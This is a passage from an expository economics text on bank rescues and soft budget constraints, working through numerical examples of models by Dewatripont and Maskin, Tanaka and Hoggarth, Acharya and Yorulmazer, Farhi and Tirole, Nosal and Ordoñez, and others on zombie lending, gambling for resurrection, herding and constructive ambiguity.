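3. A quick project finishes and pays off. A slow one has produced nothing, and the lender now knows that it is slow.
4. The lender either stops the slow project or pays for a second stage.

Suppose each stage costs 100 and a quick project brings in 140. A finished slow project brings in either 250 or nothing. The chance of 250 is 80% if the lender has supervised the project closely, at a cost of 70, and 30% otherwise. The lender takes all the money, and the entrepreneur gets only private benefits such as experience and reputation. These are worth 20 to her if the project is finished, but she loses 10 if it stops halfway.

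| | Lender | Entrepreneur |
|---|---|---|
| Quick project | 40 | 20 |
| Slow project, stopped | −100 | −10 |
| Slow project, supervised and finished | −70 | 20 |

Once the lender finds that a project is slow, supervising and finishing it costs another 170 and brings in 200 on average, so finishing is 30 better than stopping. But the whole project has cost 270, so the lender still loses 70. Even after adding the entrepreneur's 20, the two together are 50 worse off than if the project had never started.

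Entrepreneurs with slow projects foresee that the lender will fund them to completion, so they apply. If eight of every ten applicants have quick projects, the lender makes 320 on those and loses 140 on the other two. It still makes a profit overall, so it keeps lending. If it could commit to stopping slow projects, nobody would propose one, and it would keep the full 320.

The lender would have refused a slow project if it had recognised one at the start, but it learns that the project is slow only when finishing it has become worthwhile.

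A government is likely to refinance a slow project more readily than a private lender. Dewatripont and Maskin point out that an authority concerned with everyone's gains would do so because it would also count the entrepreneur's benefit. A government that counts the external cost of failure, *c*, would too. If finishing a slow project brought in only 150 for the extra 170, a private lender would stop it, but a government that expected the closure to cost other people 100 would pay to finish it.

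### Why several lenders can be stricter than one

Now suppose the first lender has only enough money for the first stage, so a second lender has to pay for the next one. The second lender cannot see how closely the first has supervised the project.

If the second lender assumes close supervision, it expects to be repaid four times in five, so it asks for 125 of the 250 to recover its 100 on average. That leaves 125 for the first lender. Supervision raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points, which is now worth only 62.5 to the first lender. Since supervising costs 70, the first lender does not do it. The second lender anticipates this and refuses to put in 100, because an unsupervised project brings in only 75 on average. The slow project then stops, so entrepreneurs with slow projects do not apply.

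Lenders make the first payment to slow projects because they lack the information to identify them, and a similar lack of information leads lenders to refuse the second payment. As in Crémer's arm's-length relationships, someone who knows less can make a more believable threat. Dewatripont and Maskin also mention a simpler reason why splitting credit may work. Several creditors have more trouble agreeing to new terms than a single creditor does.

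In Dewatripont and Maskin's fuller model, investors choose whether to form small lenders or large ones, where size means how much money a lender has available to lend. Under conditions like those in the example, large lenders attract slow projects and small ones do not, so competition drives the large ones out. A large bank may be unable to refinance anything if it has tied up all its money, but a central government can print money and so cannot easily claim to have none.

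Splitting credit also discourages good projects that take a long time. A two-stage project that was certain to bring in 300 would earn 100, much more than a quick project, but its entrepreneur might be unable to find money for the second stage. Dewatripont and Maskin show that a market can settle into either of two patterns. In one, lenders are small and all projects are short. In the other, lenders are large and fund very profitable long projects along with some bad ones. The second pattern can be better for everyone. They suggest that the first resembles British and American finance, with its short horizons, and the second resembles German and Japanese finance.

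Splitting credit may also achieve little if the lenders themselves expect a rescue. *Bank Restructuring and Soft Budget Constraints in Financial Transition* models banks that refinance unprofitable firms only as a gamble on a government bailout, so the banks' soft budget constraints soften the firms' constraints too.

### Hiding losses and overstating them

In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, the lender eventually sees that a project is slow, but a bank can hide a bad loan from its regulator. Kane notes in *Masters of Illusion* that, in principle, managers must either prove that they can recover a loan or record the amount they are unlikely to get back. But a bank can keep a loss out of its accounts by renewing a loan that the borrower cannot repay, a practice often called zombie lending.

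Aghion, Bolton and Fries (1999), in *Optimal design of bank bailouts*, studied how the treatment of failing banks affects what managers reveal, with the formerly communist economies in mind. If the government treats failing banks harshly, for example by dismissing their managers, managers hide bad loans. If it is lenient, they have no need to hide losses and may overstate them to get more public money. Bruche and Llobet (2013), in *Preventing Zombie Lending*, describe a trade-off in which harsh treatment discourages risk-taking beforehand but encourages managers to hide losses afterwards, while leniency does the reverse.

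Evidence from Portugal suggests that pressure on banks can lead them to conceal losses. In 2011 some Portuguese banks unexpectedly faced higher capital requirements, so they had to fund more of their lending with shareholders' money. *When losses turn into loans* (2019) finds that these banks cut lending but also shifted credit towards distressed firms whose losses they had under-reported. A likely reason is that admitting the losses would have used up capital just when the banks needed more. The paper estimates that the resulting misallocation of labour and capital accounts for 20% of the fall in Portugal's productivity in 2012, although this figure leaves out knock-on effects across the economy.

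### Gambling for resurrection

Owners, like managers who fear dismissal, can gain from delay. In gambling for resurrection, a firm that is insolvent or nearly so takes a risk that is unlikely to succeed, because its owners would keep the gains and others would bear most of the losses.

An invented bank, similar to those in *Resolving banking crises* (Tanaka and Hoggarth, 2006), has made 100 loans of 1 each and owes its depositors 90. Good loans repay in full. The bank can sell a bad loan now for 0.4 or hold it. If it holds its bad loans, there is a 25% chance that they all repay in full, and otherwise they repay nothing, so a bad loan it holds is worth 0.25 on average.

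| Bad loans | Owners get if bank sells | Owners get if bank waits | Depositors lose if bank sells | Depositors lose if bank waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 6.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 2.5 | 0 | 3.75 |
| 20 | 0 | 2.5 | 2 | 7.5 |
| 30 | 0 | 2.5 | 8 | 15 |

If a bank with 20 bad loans sells them, it has 88, which is 2 less than it owes, so its owners get nothing. If it waits, the owners have a 25% chance of getting 10. Waiting gains the owners 2.5 on average and costs the depositors, or whoever insures them, an average of 5.5 more than selling would.

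The bank with 15 bad loans could still pay everyone, but it also waits because its owners have only 1 left to lose. In this example, banks start to gamble when they have more than 12.5 bad loans but become insolvent only above about 16.7.

The bank's owners in this example gamble because of limited liability, and they would do so even if they were certain that no government would rescue the bank. Moral hazard from expected rescue can affect a healthy firm, whereas gambling for resurrection starts after losses have left the owners with little or nothing to protect. A believable promise never to rescue banks would reduce the first problem but would not lead a bank with 20 bad loans to sell them.

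Public money may not stop the gambling either. Suppose the government lends the bank another 10, which the bank must repay after its depositors but before its shareholders get anything. The owners still get nothing from selling and 2.5 from waiting. If the government instead buys new shares for 10, all the shareholders together get 8 from selling and 5 from waiting, so selling becomes better. Tanaka and Hoggarth reach the same conclusion in their model. However, an OECD survey they cite found that rich countries had more often used loans like the one above.

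### Paying banks to sell their bad loans

If regulators could see that a bank had 20 bad loans, they could order the bank to sell them. When regulators can't see the bad loans, they may have to pay the bank to sell them.

Paying banks for every loan they report as bad would encourage false reports. At 0.6 per loan, a bank with 5 bad loans could report 20 and gain an extra 9. Aghion and colleagues proposed helping a bank only if it liquidates its bad loans. In a version that Tanaka and Hoggarth analyse, the payment starts only above a threshold, to avoid paying banks that would have sold their bad loans anyway.

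In the example, the government could pay 0.6 for each loan a bank sells beyond the first 12.5. A bank with 20 bad loans would receive 4.5 and could repay its depositors, leaving its owners with 2.5, the same as they would get from waiting. A slightly larger payment would therefore persuade them to sell. The same is true of a bank with 15 or 30 bad loans. A bank with only 5 has no reason to cheat. If it passed off 15 good loans as bad by selling them for 0.4 each, it would lose 9 on the sales and receive only 4.5 from the government.

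If the government insures the deposits, the scheme cuts the government's average cost for a bank with 20 bad loans from 7.5 to 4.5. With full information, the government could have ordered the sale and paid depositors only 2. The extra 2.5 goes to the owners to persuade them to give up the gamble.

Bruche and Llobet design a scheme in which banks pay a fee to join and then sell their bad loans to the government. In the example, a fee of 7.5 and a price of 1 per loan would give the same result as the payment above. In their more general model, the government offers a menu of fees and prices, and banks with more bad loans choose a higher fee in return for a higher price. The owners do no better than they would without the scheme, so banks that expect it are no less careful in choosing borrowers. But the government must be able to estimate what bad loans would fetch now and how they might turn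 out later. If it overestimated the value of waiting, the owners would gain from the scheme, and banks that expected this would have less reason to choose borrowers carefully.

A government prepared to close banks has a cheaper option. Suppose it orders every bank's owners to put in another 4, to be held in safe assets, and closes any bank whose owners refuse. The owners of an insolvent bank refuse, because they would be paying 4 for a 25% chance of 14, which is worth only 3.5. The owners of the bank with 15 bad loans comply, because they can put in 4, sell the loans and end up with 5. The demand separates solvent banks from insolvent ones, and Tanaka and Hoggarth show that a regulator who uses it can do as well as one who sees every loan.

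However, it works only if the threat of closure is believable and the assets of closed banks fetch their full value. Governments are often reluctant to close large banks. According to Tanaka and Hoggarth, Thailand liquidated 56 finance companies but only one commercial bank in the East Asian crisis of the late 1990s.

### How delay joins gambling to moral hazard

A bank that can hide losses also has less reason to avoid them. Suppose careful lending leaves the bank in the example with 5 bad loans and careless lending leaves it with 20. If the regulator could see the loans and force their sale, the owners would get 7 after careful lending and nothing after careless lending. If the bank can hide its condition and wait, the owners still get 2.5 after careless lending. The benefit of care falls from 7 to 4.5, so the owners would no longer take precautions that cost 5 or 6. Tanaka and Hoggarth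 prove more generally that a manager makes less effort to keep a bank sound if its shareholders can expect to get something even when it is insolvent.

An expected rescue makes waiting more attractive. Suppose the government rescues the bank when the gamble fails, leaving the owners with shares worth 2. Waiting is then worth 4 to the owners of the bank with 20 bad loans, and the benefit of careful lending falls to 3. The bank would also start to gamble sooner, at 10 bad loans instead of 12.5. If uninsured creditors also expect a rescue, they have less reason to look for hidden losses or withdraw their money, so the bank can wait longer.

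The delay also makes the eventual rescue more expensive, because a shortfall of 2 grows to 10 three times out of four. A government that has insured the deposits has to cover this larger loss whether or not it keeps the bank open, so its decision still depends mostly on *c*.

Regulators sometimes let a bank they suspect is weak carry on in the hope that it will recover, a practice economists call forbearance. A 2002 OECD survey found that 11 of 18 member countries had used it and that losses had often grown as a result. These cases do not show how much of the delay was due to poor information, since a regulator may know about the losses and still be afraid to close the bank.

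Japan's banking crisis in the 1990s involved both concealed losses and a delayed resolution. In *Incentive Effects of Conditional Bank Recapitalisation*, Aghion, Bolton and Fries (2001) attribute the country's long recession largely to the delay. Banks kept insolvent borrowers alive by continuing to lend to them, and research cited by Bruche and Llobet argues that these firms prevented more efficient ones from entering the market, much as Bagehot had warned.

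## Several firms, and not knowing whether a failure is isolated

A firm's chance of rescue can depend on how many other firms are failing. If a government rescues firms only when many are failing, each firm has a reason to take the same risks as the others. But a government often can't tell at first whether a failing firm is the only one, and this uncertainty may make firms more careful.

### Too many to fail

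In *Too many to fail*, Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007) explain why a government might let one bank fail but rescue two that fail together. If one fails, a healthy bank can buy it and run it well. If both fail, the only buyers are outsiders who know less about banking, so the government may prefer to keep both open with public money.

Suppose each of two banks has an 80% chance of surviving. A bank that stays open is worth 30 in future profit if bankers run it and 18 if outsiders do, so a surviving bank can buy a failed one for 18 and gain 12. If both banks fail, selling them to outsiders wastes 12 per bank. If the government rescues them instead, it gives up the sale price of 18 per bank and has to raise more in taxes. If those extra taxes cause a further loss of 6 per bank, rescue is cheaper than selling. Suppose the rescue leaves the old owners with 60% of the shares, worth 18.

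Each bank fails 20% of the time, whether or not the two lend to the same industry. Both fail 4% of the time if they lend to different industries, but 20% of the time if they lend to the same one, because they then survive or fail together. Apart from their own bank's profits when it survives, each bank's owners expect 0.16 × 12 + 0.04 × 18 = 2.6 if the banks choose different industries and 0.2 × 18 = 3.6 if they choose the same one. They therefore choose the same industry, and a supervisor who examined each bank separately would see no extra risk.

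In this model, banks herd whenever a rescue is worth more to the owners than the chance to buy a failed rival cheaply. The government could make rescue less attractive by taking more shares. If it left the owners with 30%, a rescue would be worth only 9 to them and they would choose different industries. But Acharya and Yorulmazer assume that owners with too small a stake run a bank badly for their own benefit. If owners must keep half the shares to have an incentive to run it well, a rescue is worth at least 15 to them, and they still herd.

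The government could instead announce that it will sell all failed banks to outsiders. In the example this would be the better policy if the banks believed it, because they would then spread their risks. But once both had failed, rescue would again be cheaper, so the announcement is not credible.

Small banks have more reason to herd than large ones. A small bank can't afford to buy a large one, so it gains nothing by being the only survivor, and it may get a rescue if it fails alongside the large one. The large bank can expect a rescue whether or not the small one fails, and would rather survive alone and buy the small one. Acharya and Yorulmazer cite research showing that American regional banks followed 24 large banks in lending to poorer countries before the debt crisis of 1982–84. This fits their model, but small banks may also have copied large ones because they thought them better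 informed. Acharya and Yorulmazer also acknowledge that managers may herd to protect their reputations.

### Help that reaches every firm

Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, show that firms may also take larger risks because others do. A government that cannot see which banks are in distress may have to rely on help it cannot aim at particular firms, such as a cut in interest rates. Cheap credit mostly attracts banks that need to borrow, whereas gifts of money would also go to banks that do not. But low interest rates also finance bad projects elsewhere in the economy. This damage is about the same however many banks need help, so a rate cut is worthwhile only if many do.

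Suppose a crisis will hit all ten firms in an industry. A firm can survive it by building a reserve beforehand, which costs 5. Without a reserve or help, it fails, losing 20 itself and costing other people 15. Help costs the government 5 for each firm without a reserve, plus a fixed 45 in damage to the rest of the economy. Saving a firm prevents the loss of 15 to other people at a cost of 5, for a gain of 10, so the government outweighs the 45 in damage only if at least five firms lack reserves, and otherwise it doesn't help.

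If all the other firms have reserves, a firm would save 5 but lose 20 by going without, so it builds one too. If none of the others has a reserve, help is certain, and building one would waste 5. It is therefore an equilibrium for every firm to have a reserve, and also for none to have one. The firms prefer to have none, which saves them 50 in total but costs the government 95. Farhi and Tirole quote Charles Prince, who said in 2007, as head of Citigroup, that "as long as the music is playing, you have to get up and dance."

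Banks in their model also choose to fail at the same time as other banks. This reverses the usual advice in finance, which is to value investments that do well when everything else does badly.

They propose requiring banks to hold cash reserves or, equivalently, to limit their short-term debt. The rule need not cover every firm. If six of the ten firms in the example had to hold reserves, at most four could lack them. The government would never help so few, so the other four would build reserves voluntarily. Farhi and Tirole similarly recommend that, if regulation is costly, it should focus on the banks a government would be most tempted to rescue. Breaking up large banks would achieve nothing in their model, because the total amount at risk would stay the same. They accept that it could help if the failure of a large bank did more harm than the failure of several small ones of the same total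 size.

Firms may also prepare less for a worse crisis. If the crisis would hit only four of the ten firms in the example, and nobody knew which, the government would never find it worthwhile to help. A reserve would then be worth 0.4 × 20 = 8 to each firm, so all ten would build one.

### When firms can make a crisis less likely

The firms in this example cannot prevent the crisis, but in Baris's two-firm model, each firm's effort reduces the chance of a shock that would hit both firms. It also reduces that firm's own chance of failing if the shock occurs.

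Suppose a precaution costs 8 and lowers the chance of a shock by 10 percentage points, and the shock costs each of two firms 50 on average. The precaution is worth 5 to the firm that takes it and 5 to the other firm, so neither takes it, even though it is worth 10 to them together. Baris compares this to a public good that nobody pays enough for. He also proves that each firm takes less care the more the other takes. An expected rescue that cut each firm's loss to 20 would make the problem worse, because the precaution would then be worth only 2 to each firm.

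Baris concludes that two firms each take less care than they would without a rescue when the rescuer can see each firm's effort and would help both. He then extends the result to a rescuer that sees only an aggregate indicator, such as interest rates or the money supply, which he assumes reflects both firms' efforts.

This assumption lets the rescuer judge how likely a shock is, but not how much to pay each firm, because that depends on how careful the firm has been. Baris does not work out what a rescuer would pay if it knew only the indicator, so he has not shown that his result still holds.

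Some of the moral hazard probably remains when there is more than one firm, because the insurance effect requires only that firms expect help. The strategic effect should be weaker, since one firm's carelessness would move the indicator only slightly and might raise the payment to both firms. With many firms, the strategic effect would almost disappear.

If only one firm can expect help, Baris's assumptions imply that the other takes *more* care, because the first firm's carelessness makes a shock more likely and nobody will help the second. Every shock in the model hits both firms, so the model cannot show what a rescuer does when it is unsure whether a failure is isolated.

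### Waiting to see who else is in trouble

In *Uncertainty as Commitment*, Nosal and Ordoñez (2013) study a government that sees a bank in distress but does not know whether others will follow. They find that this uncertainty can make banks as careful as a binding promise of no rescue would.

Their simplest version has two banks. Each has a project that will bring in 40, and 10 in cash that it can spend or save. There is a 20% chance that neither project gets into trouble, a 40% chance that just one does and a 40% chance that both do. A project in trouble is lost unless it gets another 10. A bank that has saved a fraction of that 10 can rescue the same fraction of its project. A healthy bank earns enough to take over the other's project. The government can also provide the money, but raising 10 costs society 30, and its help goes to both banks whether or not they need it.

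If the government could see how many projects were in trouble, it would leave an isolated failure to the healthy bank and rescue both banks in a general crisis. Savings would then help a bank only when it alone was in trouble, which happens 20% of the time. Saving 10 would bring in only 8 on average, so neither bank would save. If the government could commit to never helping, savings would be useful 60% of the time and bring in 24 on average, so both banks would save the full 10. Society would be better off by 8 on average with this commitment.

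Now suppose the government cannot commit and sees only one bank in distress. Nosal and Ordoñez assume banks run out of money one after another, starting with the one that has saved less. If that bank is in trouble, there is a two-in-three chance that the other is too. The table shows the gain to society from each government response when the banks have saved nothing.

| | Isolated failure | General crisis | Average |
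|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue at once | −10 | 20 | 10 |
| Wait | 30 | 10 | 16.7 |

A rescued project brings in 40 and the money costs 30, so the rescue gains 10. In an isolated failure, an immediate rescue also gives the healthy bank 10 that it does not need, and this transfer loses 20. If the government waits, the healthy bank takes over the project for 10 and gains 30. In a general crisis, waiting loses one project, but the government then sees the other bank in distress and rescues it.

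Waiting is therefore better on average. More generally, let *y* be the gain from a private takeover, *x* the gain from a rescue and *z* the gain from giving money to a healthy bank, which is negative. The government waits if

probability of a general crisis < 1 − *x*/(*y* − *z*)

In the example, the right side is 1 − 10/(30 + 20), or 80%.

Since the government waits, the first bank to run out of money in a general crisis fails and the other is rescued. If both have saved 4, each has an even chance of running out first and losing the remaining six-tenths of its project, worth 24. A bank that saves slightly more than its rival will not run out first, which is worth 0.4 × 0.5 × 24 = 4.8 and costs almost nothing. The rival then has the same reason to save a little more, and this continues until both have saved 10.

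Nosal and Ordoñez call this strategic restraint and compare it to a price war, in which sellers keep undercutting each other. In the end neither bank needs a rescue. The rescuer's ignorance has the same effect as a commitment not to rescue, as it does with a single firm whose precautions the rescuer cannot see, but here the restraint comes from competition between the banks.

Their two historical cases show that uncertainty does not always lead a government to wait. When American officials let Lehman Brothers file for bankruptcy in September 2008, they partly hoped that another company would take it over and that the system would recover without public money. In 1984, officials were also unsure what would happen if the bank Continental Illinois failed, but they rescued it. William Isaac, the head of the deposit insurer, said his staff's best estimate, from sparse figures, was that its collapse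 might threaten or bring down more than 2,000 other banks. In the model, a government that thinks a general crisis is likely enough rescues at once, and banks that expect this save nothing.

### What weakens the restraint

A government is less willing to wait when one failure can cause others, because letting a bank fail is then more dangerous, and when there are few banks, because it is less likely that a healthy one can take over. It will also rescue a very large bank even if that bank fails first, because smaller banks can't afford to buy it. The large bank then has no reason to save, and a small bank needs to save only slightly more than nothing to avoid failing first. Nosal and Ordoñez describe the large bank as a shield for the small one.

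Restraint also depends on how much control banks have over the order in which they fail. If luck affects how much cash a bank has, saving a little more makes it less likely to fail first but does not guarantee that it won't. In the fuller model, banks then save less than they would if the government could commit to no rescue, and their saving falls further as luck matters more.

Insurance between banks can remove the government's uncertainty. If each bank owns part of the other's project, a bank that is in trouble alone gets money from the healthy one and lasts longer, so an early failure reveals a general crisis. In the basic version of the model, even a little insurance lets the government tell an isolated failure from a general crisis, and the banks go back to saving nothing. If luck also affects when banks run out of money, a limited amount of insurance does no harm. The herding that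 Acharya and Yorulmazer describe could also undo the banks' restraint, because if banks that had all lent to the same borrowers failed on the same day, the government would have little doubt that the crisis was general.

The model also assumes that the government cannot keep the first bank alive with small payments while it learns more. If it could, failing first would not be a disadvantage. Nosal and Ordoñez think the assumption is realistic for financial firms that depend on overnight loans. They concede that it is less plausible for other firms, such as carmakers and airlines, which governments can help gradually.

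Even when banks do save, society may not be better off, because they have less to spend or invest. In the simple version, full saving is best for society only if raising public money is very costly or general crises are very common. In the example, raising 10 of public money costs society 30. If it cost only 15, full saving would be better only if a general crisis were more likely than not.

A government that can rank firms may be able to produce the same competition without being uncertain about the crisis. In *Let the Worst One Fail*, Philippon and Wang analyse a policy of supporting the banks that perform best and closing or merging those that perform worst. They show that this can prevent moral hazard even if the government cannot commit to withholding money from the banking system as a whole. The government needs to know which banks have done worst, but not whether the crisis is general.

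### When rescue makes care more worthwhile

Contagion weakens strategic restraint, but it also means a rescue can encourage care by protecting careful banks from the failures of others. Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski call this systemic insurance, and credit Cordella and Levy Yeyati with a similar argument in 2003 about shocks from the wider economy. In Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski's model, the danger comes from other banks, so it depends on how careful those banks are.

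Each of two banks chooses *q*, the probability that its own loans hold up, at a cost of ½*mq*². The other bank chooses *Q*. If the other bank fails without a rescue, there is a probability *s* that its failure spreads. The government rescues a failing bank with probability *h*, which prevents any spread and leaves the rescued bank's owners with a share *k* of the profit, *V*, that they would have made if they had succeeded. The bank's expected payoff is

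[*q* · (1 − *s*(1 − *h*)(1 − *Q*)) + (1 − *q*) · *hk*] · *V* − ½*mq*²

and its best choice of care is

*q* = [1 − *s*(1 − *h*)(1 − *Q*) − *hk*] · *V*/*m*

A higher chance of rescue, *h*, affects this choice in two ways. It makes the bank less likely to suffer from the other's failure, which encourages care in proportion to *s*(1 − *Q*). It also pays the owners something when their own loans fail, which discourages care in proportion to *k*. For a given *Q*, the expectation of rescue therefore increases care only if

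*s*(1 − *Q*) > *k*

If the other bank's loans fail 30% of the time and half of those failures would spread, the owners of a rescued bank must keep less than 15% of the profit.

Both banks respond to the prospect of rescue, and each one's care makes the other's more worthwhile. Once both have adjusted, rescue increases care if

*s* > *mk*/[*m* − (1 − *k*)*V*]

Suppose *V* is 80, *m* is 100 and 60% of failures would spread. Without rescues, each bank chooses a 62% chance that its loans hold up. The table shows what happens if rescue is certain.

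| Share of profit that rescued owners keep | Chance that loans hold up | Contagion risk above which rescue increases care |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72% | 36% |
| 30% | 56% | 68% |
| 50% | 40% | 83% |

Rescue makes the banks more careful when owners keep 10%, but the usual moral hazard outweighs this effect when they keep 30% or more. Taking more from the owners therefore improves incentives, as it did in Acharya and Yorulmazer's model until the owners had too little left to run the bank well.

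Banks may also be able to protect themselves from contagion, for example by avoiding borrowers who would suffer most in a recession. An expected rescue discourages this. Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski find that rescue can still make banks more careful overall, provided such protection is expensive and rescued owners keep little.

Contagion also gives banks a reason to take the same risks even if no rescue is possible. If another bank's failure would bring it down anyway, a bank loses less by taking the same risks as the other, so that both succeed or fail together. A rescue that stops contagion weakens this motive, but only if the government will help a bank that fails alone. If help is much more likely when several banks fail, and it leaves the owners with enough, banks again have a reason to take the same risks. Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski assume that the government keeps its promises, but they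 point out that where rescue would encourage care, a government might promise to help any failing bank and then refuse one that failed alone, which is the opposite of the usual commitment problem.

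## What a rescuer can do in advance: reputation, ambiguity and conditions

Firms often do not know how willing a government is to pay for a rescue. The government may have money ready, or it may face a hostile parliament and high borrowing costs. A government that cannot bind itself to a policy can still benefit from this doubt, because firms judge its willingness partly by what it does when the first firm fails.

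### Looking tough without frightening depositors

Shapiro and Skeie (2013), in *Information Management in Banking Crises*, study a regulator that deals with two banks in turn. Only the regulator knows how much it costs to raise public money and whether each bank is sound or weak. It can rescue a weak bank, close it, or leave it alone in the hope that it recovers. The second bank's owners and depositors watch what happens to the first. The owners may take more risk if they expect a rescue, and the depositors may withdraw their money if they don't expect one.

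Suppose a bank owes its depositors 104. Its assets bring in 120 in good times, which have a probability of 80%. In bad times a sound bank can still repay everyone, but a weak one has only 60. The owners of a weak bank can switch to a risky plan that brings in 130 in good times and 20 in bad times, which gives the same average return. If a bank fails or the regulator closes it, other people lose 30. Raising 100 of public money costs society an extra 5 if the regulator is "willing" and an extra 50 if it is "reluctant". The table gives the average cost to society of each response to a weak bank. Closure costs 38, which is the 30 that other people lose plus 8 of wasted asset value.

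| Weak bank's plan | Leave alone | Rescue by willing regulator | Rescue by reluctant regulator | Close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 6 | 2.2 | 22 | 38 |
| Risky | 6 | 4.2 | 42 | 38 |

The regulator can leave a bank alone only if depositors stay. Suppose they stay with a bank on the safe plan but run from one on the risky plan unless the regulator acts. A willing regulator would rescue the risky bank, but a reluctant one would close it, since 38 is less than 42. In good times, the risky plan therefore gives the owners 26 if the regulator is willing and nothing if it is reluctant, while the safe plan gives them 16 either way. The owners choose the safe plan if they put the chance of a reluctant regulator above 10/26, or about 38%.

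A willing regulator would prefer to rescue the first weak bank, because a rescue costs 2.2 and leaving the bank alone costs 6. But a reluctant regulator would leave the bank alone, so a rescue would reveal that the regulator was willing, and the second bank would choose the risky plan. In one equilibrium, the willing regulator leaves the first bank alone too. The second bank then learns nothing about the regulator, and it chooses the safe plan if it already thought the chance of a reluctant regulator was above 38%.

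Buchanan's strategic courage has a firmer basis when firms are unsure what a government wants, because a refusal can then keep them in doubt about its next decision. If they knew exactly what it wanted, they would learn nothing about that decision from one refusal.

By refusing to rescue the first bank, the willing regulator loses 3.8 and saves only 2 if the second bank is weak. Because the model has just one later bank, refusing is worthwhile only if the regulator also gains from keeping depositors calm. Depositors are quicker to run when banks may have taken more risk, and the regulator may then have to put money into sound banks to prove that they are sound.

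In another equilibrium, a reluctant regulator rescues the first weak bank so that depositors elsewhere will think it is willing to rescue banks. In the numerical example this costs 22 instead of 6, so it makes sense only if public money is just slightly too expensive or if runs would be very harmful. Shapiro and Skeie cite Ireland, which guaranteed its banks although they were too large for it to support. The guarantee prevented runs until help came from the European Union. In a third equilibrium, each kind of regulator does what it prefers. The model does not determine which of the three will occur.

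A regulator would like firms to think it is short of money, so that they take less risk, and creditors to think it has plenty, so that they do not run. But both groups judge its resources from the same decision, so it cannot give them different impressions.

Shapiro and Skeie suggest that reputation played a part in the decision to let Lehman Brothers fail, though they accept that its effect is hard to isolate. This is doubtful, since Casey and Posner note that Timothy Geithner, Ben Bernanke and Henry Paulson, the officials most closely involved, all denied that they meant to discourage risk-taking. Lehman's creditors had seen the government save another investment bank, Bear Stearns, a few months earlier, so the refusal to rescue Lehman surprised them. The panic that followed shows how creditors, the second audience, can react.

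### Constructive ambiguity

Many central banks decline to say which banks they would rescue, a policy known as constructive ambiguity. Central bankers have argued that banks would take full advantage of a published rescue policy. Freixas (1999), in *Optimal Bail-Out, Conditionality and Creative Ambiguity*, points out that this argument conflicts with the usual assumption that banks work out what to expect whether or not anyone announces it. He instead justifies ambiguity on the grounds that rescuing some banks at random can be better than rescuing all or none.

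The invented example of the Samaritan's dilemma shows why. In it, the firm takes care only if it thinks the chance of help is below one half. If the external cost of failure, *c*, is 100, the government loses 40 on average if it always helps and 50 if it never does. If it commits to helping slightly less than half the time, it loses only about 35, because the firm takes care and still often gets help.

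However, the government has to choose the right odds of helping, and the firm has to know them. If the government helps 60% of the time, the firm is careless and the government still refuses it 40% of the time, for an average loss of 56. If the true odds are just under 50% but the firm is careless because it believes they are 70%, the loss is about 60. Both losses are larger than the loss from always helping.

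Freixas also finds that the best policy depends on how a bank has borrowed. In his example, a failing bank owes 90, and its assets are worth 80 if it stays open and 50 if it closes. If insured depositors are owed all 90, closing the bank costs the authorities 40 and rescuing it costs 10, so they rescue it. If they are owed only 45, closure costs nothing, because the assets cover the deposits and uninsured lenders bear the loss. A rescue would still cost 10, since every lender would have to be repaid. A bank that understands this can make a rescue cheaper than closure by keeping its uninsured debt below 30.

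In Freixas's model, an authority that can commit itself would do better to limit its random rescues to banks with little uninsured debt, without promising to rescue all of them. If uninsured lenders usefully monitor managers, the condition may reverse, and only banks with enough uninsured debt should qualify. When failure is costly enough, the best policy is always to rescue the bank.

But Freixas assumes that the odds are credible and that the market anticipates them perfectly, so only the result of the draw is uncertain. In *A dynamic analysis of bank bailouts and constructive ambiguity*, Eijffinger and Nijskens (2012) likewise find that random help can lead a bank to hold more capital and cash than the minimum, unless these are too expensive, but their rescuer also commits to the odds in advance. In the Samaritan example, a government facing a careful firm in trouble loses 20 by helping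 and 50 by refusing, so it would want to ignore any draw that went against the firm. Outsiders could not easily check whether it had drawn at all. The uncertain government that Nosal and Ordoñez describe does not have this problem, because waiting is its best choice at the time.

If the rescuer makes no commitment, firms can estimate their chances of rescue from past decisions. Freixas cites a sample of 104 failing banks, of which the authorities rescued 73, so a bank with no other information might put its chances at 70%. A large or well-connected bank would put them higher. Casey and Posner object to inconsistent government decisions for this reason. They argue that if uncertainty is supposed to deter firms, the government should choose which ones to rescue at random, because politically connected firms know they are connected and can expect better odds otherwise.

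Firms can also guess wrongly about whether they will be rescued. Haggard and MacIntyre (1999) found that in the Asian financial crisis, the Korean companies Hanbo and Kia both expected support that never came. Ambiguity could not deter firms that did not doubt they would be rescued. Haggard and MacIntyre consider ambiguity a crucial element in how the crisis began and how deep it became.

An uncertain rescue deters risk when firms believe the odds of rescue are low and cannot improve them by becoming weaker, larger or better connected. Keeping the odds vague adds to this deterrent only if firms or their lenders dislike not knowing them. Lenders who dislike this uncertainty may charge more before a crisis, but they may also withdraw funding during one.

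### Replacing the managers

A government that expects to rescue firms can change who benefits from the rescue. In *A Model of Optimal Government Bailouts*, Bernardo, Talley and Welch (2011) study what this can achieve when the government cannot commit to a policy, manage firms itself or see how hard managers work.

In an example based on theirs, a successful project is worth 80 to its owners and another 100 to other people. Success depends on the manager's effort, which the owners encourage with a bonus. If the project fails, restarting it costs 10 but is worth only 8 to any owner, so without help the owners would abandon it. The government can offer 2, just enough to make a restart worthwhile, funded by a tax on firms that succeed the first time. The old owners gain nothing from the restart.

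| | First attempt succeeds | Project succeeds in the end | Average value to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rescue possible | 20.0% | 20.0% | 32.0 |
| Rescue, manager replaced | 17.7% | 34.1% | 46.8 |
| Rescue, manager kept | 16.5% | 33.2% | 45.3 |

A manager who will keep the job after a rescue has less to lose from failure and puts in less effort. Replacing the manager removes this insurance effect. The remaining fall, from 20% to 17.7%, comes entirely from the tax, which makes success less valuable to the owners, so they offer a smaller bonus.

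To apply this condition, the government only needs to see that the firm needed a rescue. It doesn't have to judge whether the manager was careless or unlucky. The threat of dismissal is believable because the government loses nothing by replacing a manager with someone just as capable. It is less believable when only the old managers understand the firm, because the government may then keep them after the firm fails, even though committing in advance to dismiss them would have been better. Bernardo and colleagues suggest writing dismissal into the terms of a bank's debt, so that it happens automatically when poor results turn the debt into shares.

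Dismissal also gives managers a reason to hide losses, as in the model by Aghion and colleagues, and does little to deter those who have already collected large bonuses. Bernardo and colleagues criticise the American bank rescues of 2008–09 because the government removed few of the managers responsible and made little attempt to recover their pay.

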